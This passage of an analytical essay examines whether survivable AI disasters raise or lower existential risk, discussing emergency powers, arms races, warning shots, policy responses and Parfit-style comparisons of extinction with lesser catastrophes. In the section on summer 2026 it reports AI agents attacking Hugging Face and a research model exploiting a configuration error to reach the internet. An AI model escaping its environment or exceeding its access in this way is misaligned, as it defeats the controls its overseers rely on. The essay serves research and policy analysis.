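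### Emergency powers that never end

During an AI disaster, a government might take control of networks, travel and food supplies for good reasons. It could then use these powers to find and silence its opponents, and refuse to give up the powers when the emergency ended.

Much of the necessary equipment would already be in place. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that countries in every major region of the world, including advanced democracies and closed autocracies, were using AI surveillance. Feldstein also found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often failed to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

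None of this makes a dictatorship permanent. In February 1933, after a fire at the German parliament, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree. The decree stayed in force until foreign armies defeated the regime twelve years later. A permanent regime would have to control or outlast every foreign rival, and survive the deaths of its leaders and rebellions by its own soldiers.

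AI might remove some of the weaknesses of past dictatorships, for example by replacing soldiers who could refuse orders. That makes a permanent dictatorship more plausible than it was in 1933, but the spread of surveillance cameras is evidence only for the early steps toward one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance raises the probability of a lasting global autocracy, but they don't estimate by how much.

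### A second disaster

Survivors of one disaster may be too weak to withstand another. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) worked through an example in *Double Catastrophe*. Countries counter global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles don't stay there for long, so the spraying has to continue. A war or pandemic then causes society to collapse, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it. The survivors face this warming when they are least able to adapt. Baum and his co-authors thought the outcome was hard to predict, but they included human extinction among the plausible worst cases.

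In this scenario, the first disaster causes the second, so the two don't have to coincide by chance. The first could be an AI disaster instead of a war or pandemic. An AI disaster could also make other dangers worse if societies had come to rely on AI to contain them. If governments had to shut down AI systems that detected new diseases, for example, an outbreak could spread further before anyone noticed it.

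The second disaster would still have to kill every group of survivors or stop all of them from ever rebuilding. A collapse could protect people from some dangers while exposing them to others. A virus spreads more slowly when nobody flies, and a cyberattack does little to a village without computers. Rapid warming is a better candidate because it would affect every region, but this scenario requires countries to have begun cooling the planet on a large scale before the collapse.

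### Hurried AI development

A disaster could also lead governments to build more powerful AI too quickly. They might want it for defence or rebuilding, and might fear that a rival would get it first. Developers under that pressure could skip safety tests and release a misaligned system that took permanent control.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain the middle of this route. In an AI arms race, whether between states, companies, or a state and a company, developers gain by putting capability ahead of safety. If they still did this when building a system with human-level general intelligence, the result could be catastrophic.

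The first step, in which a disaster makes governments hurry AI development, is the most doubtful, because a disaster might instead frighten people into demanding stricter safeguards. A disaster that destroyed chip factories and power stations would also slow every developer down. Governments are more likely to hurry if the disaster leaves the AI industry intact and the great powers suspicious of one another, as a cyberattack of unknown origin could.

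Unlike failed recovery, this route doesn't need many deaths. An attack that killed 60 people could start a race if a government believed a rival was behind it. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how much a disaster adds to existential risk.

### Many smaller disasters

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a misaligned superintelligence taking over. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

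Her mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A fault in one AI system can spread to others that rely on its output. Some effects worsen the problem that caused them. For example, a government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more resistance and then more surveillance. Economic, political and military problems can also worsen one another. As these problems build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, and beyond some threshold even a modest shock can cause a sudden breakdown.

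A little arithmetic, not Kasirzadeh's own, shows how gradual weakening could have sudden effects. If each failure causes m further failures on average, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

$$\frac{1}{1-m}$$

failures, including itself. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5. The same increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from 5 to 10. Once m reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a chain of failures may continue until it runs out of things to break. The formula gives the size of a breakdown, however, and not how long it lasts.

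Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and messages are so convincing that public debate has almost broken down.

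Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario illustrates how damage could spread better than it illustrates the accumulative hypothesis as a whole. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the final shock is not modest. Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She says only that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

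She replies to two objections. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region became a global emergency. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the same connections help people recover. During the pandemic, for example, researchers in different countries shared data and companies shipped vaccines abroad.

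The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as a strength, because real societies are complex, and she recommends monitoring them for signs that they are approaching a threshold. But she acknowledges that researchers need better ways to tell when disruptions become critical and to calculate how they combine. The hypothesis is hard to test without a known threshold, because supporters can always say that a society that hasn't collapsed hasn't reached the threshold yet.

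Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right that nobody can rank them with confidence, since neither has a reliable probability estimate, but that isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

Ord also considers a gradual path to catastrophe, although Kasirzadeh presents him as a supporter of the decisive view because he describes a catastrophe as a single decisive event. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him on the risk of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems. This slide differs from Kasirzadeh's hypothesis because people could lose control permanently without any collapse.

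### Causing a permanent outcome or only coming before it

A survivable catastrophe can come before an existential one without helping to cause it. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic kills 50 million people in 2035, and a misaligned AI takes permanent control of the world in 2060. The pandemic may have contributed to the takeover by starting an arms race, or the same company might have built the same AI in the same year even if the pandemic had never happened.

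Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for existential risk through catastrophe, p × (1 − Q), doesn't distinguish between these histories. Here p is the chance of catastrophe and Q is the chance of then avoiding every permanent outcome. They give no estimates, but if p were 10% and Q were 95%, the risk would be 10% × 5%, or 0.5 percentage points. They point out that the formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so anyone who says the catastrophe led to the permanent outcome also has to explain how.

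Calculating what the catastrophe adds requires one more number. Let r be the existential risk that the same futures would have faced if the catastrophe had not happened. The added risk is

$$p \times [(1 - Q) - r]$$

If r is 3%, the catastrophe adds 10% × (5% − 3%), or 0.2 percentage points. The other 0.3 points would exist even without the catastrophe.

This is Ord's measure, with the catastrophe as the risk factor. If existential risk is 3% without a catastrophe, total existential risk is 10% × 5% plus 90% × 3%, or 3.2%. Preventing every such catastrophe would lower it to 3%, a reduction of 0.2 points. Crediting prevention with the full 0.5 points (10% × 5%) would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5.

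The result is sensitive to r. If r were 5%, the catastrophe would add no existential risk, although permanent outcomes would follow it just as often. If r were 8%, it would reduce existential risk by 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because people responded by making AI safer. A disaster could also cause some permanent outcomes and prevent others, and the formula gives only the net effect.

Nobody can observe r directly, because the same future can't both include a disaster and not include it. Comparing futures that have a catastrophe with others that don't is not good enough either. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI:

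| | Careless world | Careful world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a survivable catastrophe | 18% | 2% |
| Later existential risk, with or without that catastrophe | 5.5% | 1% |

In this constructed example, the overall chance of a survivable catastrophe is 10%. Existential risk is about 5% in futures that have one and about 3% in futures that don't. The two-point difference arises because carelessness causes both survivable and existential catastrophes. The example assumes that a survivable catastrophe does not itself raise existential risk.

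The forecasts of permanent AI catastrophes don't settle the matter. In the 2022 tournament, an AI that killed a tenth of humanity on its way to killing everyone would count towards both the catastrophe and extinction forecasts. The ratio between them therefore includes disasters that kept getting worse until everyone died, as well as any that led to extinction through war or hurried development. It also doesn't include an estimate of r.

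Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring smaller steps instead, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, whether their intervention works, and how well essential services recover from a particular disruption. These studies are feasible and could rule out some bad assumptions. But a city recovering from a blackout can get help from outside, so its recovery is not a direct estimate of Q for a global disaster.

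Q can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge a policy. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe in the earlier example consists of an 8% chance of a milder disaster with a Q of 99% and a 2% chance of a severe one with a Q of 79%. The average Q is 95%, and the existential risk through catastrophe is 0.5 percentage points, as before. A policy that prevented all the milder disasters would lower Q to 79%, because only the severe ones would be left. Society might seem more fragile, but a catastrophe would be only a fifth as likely, and existential risk through catastrophe would have fallen to 0.42 points.

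## Do smaller disasters lead societies to prevent larger ones?

Sometimes they do. Disasters have led to new safety rules within months when people agreed on the cause and someone had a remedy ready. At other times they have led to weak rules, or to strong rules against a different danger. The AI incidents of summer 2026 led OpenAI to quickly change how it trains its models, but by early December Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of advanced AI.

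The answer affects whether survivable AI disasters would raise or lower existential risk.

### How a disaster can change policy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that governments may not act on AI until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* gives the usual reasoning, which is that pauses in AI development and mandatory oversight look politically impossible now, but politicians might seriously discuss them after an incident made the danger concrete.

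Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event. In John Kingdon's theory, policy changes when people are paying attention to a problem, experts already have a workable solution, and the political mood favours it. Kingdon called the short period when all three conditions hold a policy window. Attention fades, so a solution that takes three years to draft may arrive after the window has closed.

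People also have to agree on what caused the disaster, because different causes call for different remedies.

### Nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and COVID-19

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led the US nuclear regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning. By December, the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries studied the accident but signed no treaty, since it had done no harm outside the United States.

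The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and governments agreed on two treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

The two treaties adopted after Chernobyl were binding, but they did little to prevent another explosion. One requires governments to warn other countries about a nuclear accident, and the other helps countries get assistance afterwards. Plant operators did more for prevention by forming a voluntary worldwide association to inspect one another's reactors.

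The ozone layer is a more encouraging case. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it, and the industry lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported measuring a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments responded two years later, before any mass-casualty disaster, by signing the Montreal Protocol, which has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals. Before the signing, the United Nations had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

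Even a disaster as deadly as COVID-19 has led to limited prevention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the death toll at 15 to 35 million and says societies have still done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that US politicians dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending plan. Members of the World Health Organization did adopt a pandemic treaty in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

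The death toll of a disaster is a poor guide to how well people will respond. COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths, while Three Mile Island may have killed nobody. These cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often disasters lead to prevention, but they suggest that a clear cause and a prepared remedy matter a great deal.

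### The sceptical case

Soares made the best-known argument against relying on warning shots in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Early in 2021, he had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test was whether the pandemic would lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Advocates of a ban had achieved "approximately nothing", although this research should have been far easier to ban than dangerous AI research. Few researchers do gain-of-function work and little money depends on it, while dangerous AI research has huge economic forces behind it.

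According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the research was still going on largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. One obstacle to restricting it was that researchers still disagreed about whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

The cause of an AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to establish. Investigators would have to find out where the virus came from and then show that AI had made a real difference. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains why the evidence might be missing. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. The attackers could also spread their questions over several accounts, or use a model that no company was monitoring.

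Even if everyone agreed that AI was involved, they might draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they needed to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

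Such arguments can be partly right, because better defensive AI might stop the next virus. But developing it could also bring a misaligned superintelligence closer, so a response that reduced the risk of another pandemic could increase the risk of extinction.

A shock can also start a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans tried to catch up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that Congress passed a major education law less than a year after the launch, and that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. A government that saw a rival use AI to win a battle might also try to catch up.

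Small failures might not alarm anyone. The essayist Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When a weak AI threatens someone and can't carry out the threat, some people see a danger and others see a funny bug. The company patches the AI, nothing terrible happens, and people get used to the behaviour.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares (So8res on the forum LessWrong) that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. COVID-19 is only one example. Another commenter pointed to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons, and to the fixing of the Y2K computer bug. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any problem governments have solved.

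Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by Anders Sandberg finding that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Armies found chemical weapons not very effective, and CFCs had good substitutes. This suggests that powerful AI would be hard to ban, because many companies and governments want it very much. But the finding doesn't explain the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which hardly anyone wants.

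AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, whose main hope had never been government action, thought a warning shot could persuade AI companies to work harder on safety and adopt specific techniques. This seems more achievable, since a company can change its practices without a vote in Congress.

Two rough forecasts in the same discussion show how much people disagree about what would follow a warning shot:

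| | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond | 80% that society puts more into alignment and develops AI more cautiously | 50% that safety advocates have a good plan, then 35% that they have the influence to carry it out |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All of these together | under 5.6% | 0.66% |

Assuming a warning shot has happened, Larsen's numbers give a 56% chance of success and Lifland's give 0.9%. The estimates differ partly because Lifland considered only futures that would otherwise end in doom. Lifland also thought a plan would rarely change the outcome, even if advocates carried it out. Another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against Larsen's 80% estimate.

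### What followed the incidents of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of these arguments. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents, so the cause was harder to dispute than the cause of COVID-19.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

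Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training on 1 October. It had also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

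This supports Hubinger and Shah's view that companies can learn from incidents. But the repairs mostly make it harder for a model to escape, and may do little to stop it from trying. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar criticism of AI companies in general. After the fatal Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaky cooling line. AI companies can't trace a model's bad behaviour to specific causes like these, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

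It is harder to say whether the incidents caused other events that summer. Also in July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including the head of Anthropic, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, but people had worried about the speed of AI development before the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some releases because of national security concerns about what their models could do, rather than because of anything the models had already done.

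The White House had also begun to act earlier. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, internal monitoring teams, external auditors and oversight by company boards. One purpose of the controls is to prevent models from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't, which closely fits the summer's incidents. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Crowell & Moring describes it as a move towards lighter regulation.

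The accord was still in effect in December. At a meeting on the 3rd, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Nobody can yet judge whether the audits will find anything or change what the companies do.

The incidents added urgency to work in Congress, some of which had begun before them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June. The act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)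 reported on a newer bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its model in certain emergencies.

LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that traces senators' work on another bipartisan bill largely to a different cause, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

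Not all state laws were responses to the summer's events either. In May, OpenAI published its plan for complying with California's law on advanced AI.

Voters did pass strong rules on data centres in November, but they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 successful local measures to restrict them, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the number at about 33. Fewer data centres might slow AI development somewhat, but these measures do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company.

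Two bills introduced in late September aim much more directly at existential risk. They would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new government department had safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported in November that both were still in committee.

Governments completed the Chernobyl treaties in about five months. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Congress may still act, because Democrats will control it from January, and 64% of Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast. But President Trump still opposes anything that could hold the industry back. The incidents were tiny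 compared with Chernobyl, so a slow response is only weak evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands.

### Hoping for a disaster

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has often heard people on her side say that they have to hope for warning shots. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she calls this callous because the point of the work is to prevent disasters.

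She also doubts that the deaths would do much to prevent a larger disaster. Suppose a misaligned AI killed several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. People would recognise the deaths as a warning only if they already understood the danger, so campaigners would have to explain the danger beforehand anyway.

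One reply to Elmore suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians and the public are unusually willing to listen. These can occur without anyone dying. The hole in the ozone layer created one, and Coxon's resignation may have created another.

Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against waiting for a disaster, but they think prepared people could make use of one. They cite the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks to justify an invasion even though Iraq had little to do with them. Similarly, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to justify a ban. But companies that want to build AI faster can also prepare for a disaster, and they have more money.

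## How much worse is extinction than a disaster people survive?

If only people alive today count, extinction is slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. If everyone who might live later counts too, extinction could be millions of times worse than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The size of the gap depends on how many future people there would be, whether it matters if they never exist, and whether the survivors of a lesser disaster would recover.

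### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the standard comparison at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He ranked three outcomes from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He then asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

Going by deaths alone, the first difference is 99 times as great. With a population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to say the first difference was greater, but he thought the second was much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be ahead. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and have that future, but the second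 war would leave no one to do so.

Parfit's answer depends on survivors having a good chance of recovery. Suppose the future matters so much more than the present that we can ignore the immediate deaths, and let c be the probability that humanity fully recovers from a war that some people survive. That war then destroys 1 − c of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors too would destroy the remaining c. The second loss is greater than the first only if c is above 50%.

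### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about how other people would judge the outcomes. They replaced the nuclear wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the first death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes. The researchers then asked those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe best and extinction worst which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction.

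They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, which means they judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
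| It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors recover and humanity has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit predicted, most people did not judge extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is because participants focused on the victims and neglected the long term. More people judged extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which involve less immediate human suffering, although the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance.

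Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder. Some may have doubted that the future would be good. Others may not have seen it as a loss if future people never exist. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

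They also asked the plain version of the question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of 28 thought extinction uniquely bad. This small group was recruited through effective altruism channels, and many of its members had probably already encountered Parfit's argument.

### Bostrom's priority rule

Bostrom turned Parfit's judgement into a rule for action in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should follow "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A future in which a pandemic killed a billion people would still count as an OK outcome if humanity recovered. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims too.

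His calculation starts with a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives in expectation, or 100 million. He considered this a conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

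In an earlier calculation, quoted in the Alignment Forum entry *Existential risk*, Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. At that rate, leaving aside the deaths, a collapse that set humanity back 10,000 years would matter about as much as a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk.

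The case for putting existential risk first has several premises:

- **Population:** the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
- **Value:** their lives would be good on the whole, and it is better if more good lives are lived.
- **Persistence:** extinction is permanent, while the effects of a survivable disaster eventually fade.
- **Influence:** people today can change the probability of existential catastrophe, and later generations won't waste what they gain.

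The second premise depends on assumptions about the value of the future. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, points out that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future, and whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the one before. For example, if every century were worth half as much as the previous one, all the centuries after this one would together be worth no more than this one, however long humanity lasted.

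### Harm to particular people

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the second premise. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. On this view, extinction is terrible for everyone it kills, but someone who is never conceived loses nothing. A related position, neutrality, is that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. For someone who accepts neutrality, a higher estimate of the number of future lives doesn't make extinction worse, because each of those lives adds no value.

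Extinction is still a very great harm on these views. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that extinction at the time of writing would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths, so even a fairly small reduction in its probability could be highly cost-effective. But these views give little more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a disaster that kills almost as many people.

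Person-affecting views also have an awkward implication for disasters people survive. A global disaster would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If those people's lives were worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the disaster didn't harm them, even if they grew up in the ruins. On this view, a recovery that took five centuries would be little worse than one that took one century.

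One response is that people who come into existence have a complaint if others could have lived much better in their place. On this view, the long aftermath of a disaster counts, but only if people live through it. A survivable disaster followed by centuries of misery could therefore be worse than extinction.

### Expected deaths among people alive today

Anyone who counts only present lives can compare extinction with a disaster people survive using arithmetic. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and 3% for extinction. The following calculation treats these medians as one person's estimates, rounds the world's population to 8 billion, and assumes that the other 9% covers disasters people survive.

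A 3% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths, compared with 72 million for a 9% chance of killing the minimum of 800 million. Extinction therefore accounts for more than three times as many expected deaths, although it is a third as likely.

But 10% is the lowest toll that qualifies. If t is the average share of humanity that dies in a survivable catastrophe, the expected deaths are equal when

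$$0.09 \times 8\text{ billion} \times t = 240\text{ million}$$

which gives t = 1/3. Above that average, survivable catastrophes are the larger threat to people alive today. The forecasts don't say what the average is. If four in five of these disasters killed 10% of humanity and the fifth killed 90%, it would be 26%, and extinction would still come out slightly ahead.

The superforecasters' medians of 2.13% and 0.38% give a lower break-even toll, about 22%. But even at the minimum toll, the nuclear experts' medians of 8% and 0.55% imply more expected deaths from nuclear wars that humanity survives (about 60 million) than from extinction (about 44 million). Someone who cares only about present lives therefore has no general reason to put extinction first, and has to compare the two for each danger.

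These sums leave out disasters that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity, as well as injuries and the suffering of survivors. Including any of these would raise the importance of survivable disasters.

### How many future lives are at stake?

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future happy lives add value, but argues that longtermists greatly overestimate how many of them we can expect to save.

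His first objection is that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk over the whole future can require an enormous reduction in every century. To get 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive for 10 million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century, whereas Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Later generations, whom we don't control, would have to do most of the work of reducing the risk.

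The second objection is that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to the others. If N people live in each century and the risk of extinction is r per century, the expected number of people in later centuries is

$$N \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

If 10 billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the expected number of future people is 40 billion. If the risk is 1%, it is about a trillion. People often argue for preventing extinction by saying that the risk is very high, but if it stays high, preventing extinction in one century saves fewer future people, because humanity is likely to go extinct soon afterward anyway.

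Thorstad applies these two corrections to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In their most favourable case, the programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. If it lowers biological risk only in this century, and total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $250 per year of life. Thorstad estimates that leading global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

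His third objection is that the Earth may hold far fewer people than it could support. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries and continue to fall elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Birth rates could recover in the long run, and digital minds might not follow human trends, so this projection is no more certain than Bostrom's.

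Longtermists can reply that risk might be high now and then fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technology. Thorstad doubts this, but even a small chance of it would have a large effect. A 1% chance of a safe future with 10¹⁴ people adds a trillion expected lives, 25 times the 40 billion in the high-risk example. A 1% probability isn't absurdly small, so the reply is hard to dismiss. But the estimate depends mostly on how likely a permanently safe future is, and there is little evidence to settle that.

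### Adding future generations to the sum

We can add future lives to the experts' forecasts by counting each one lost as equal to one death today. If we assume for now that humanity recovers completely from every survivable catastrophe, the expected loss from these catastrophes is still 72 million lives at the minimum death toll.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives lost in extinction | Expected loss from extinction | Compared with survivable catastrophes |
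|---|---|---|---|
| Only present lives count | 0 | 240 million | 3.3 times |
| 1 billion people per century, 20% risk | 4 billion | 360 million | 5 times |
| Population declines, no later catastrophes | 25 billion | 990 million | 14 times |
| 10 billion people per century, 20% risk | 40 billion | 1.4 billion | 20 times |
| 10 billion people per century, 1% risk | 1 trillion | 30 billion | 420 times |
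| Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 300 trillion | 4 million times |

Thorstad's corrections can reduce a ratio in the millions to one between 5 and 20. That matters a great deal for deciding how much money to take from work on survivable disasters, but extinction usually still outweighs them. On these forecasts, if extinction would prevent more than 16 billion future lives, it outweighs survivable catastrophes even if every such catastrophe killed almost everyone. Only the first two rows fall below that number.

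The assumption of complete recovery has a much larger effect. Using standard models of population growth, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) find in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective* that the argument relies on the population at least partly recovering after a disaster short of extinction.

Suppose the average number of children per person doesn't depend on population size. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, evenly across all ages, then also prevents a tenth of all later births. If such a disaster has a 9% chance of happening and extinction has a 3% chance, the expected losses are 0.9% and 3% of all present and future lives. The expected loss from extinction is 3.3 times as large, whether the future holds 25 billion people or 10¹⁶. The two losses would again be equal if the survivable disaster killed a third of humanity.

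Europe regained its population within two centuries of the Black Death, which is some evidence that populations recover after disasters. But medieval populations grew when there was more food and land for each person. In rich countries today, people have few children although food is plentiful, so survivors with more land each might not have larger families. If the population stayed low, preventing a large survivable disaster would be much closer in value to preventing extinction than Bostrom's rule suggests. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that some other ways of producing lasting benefits are at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

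### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

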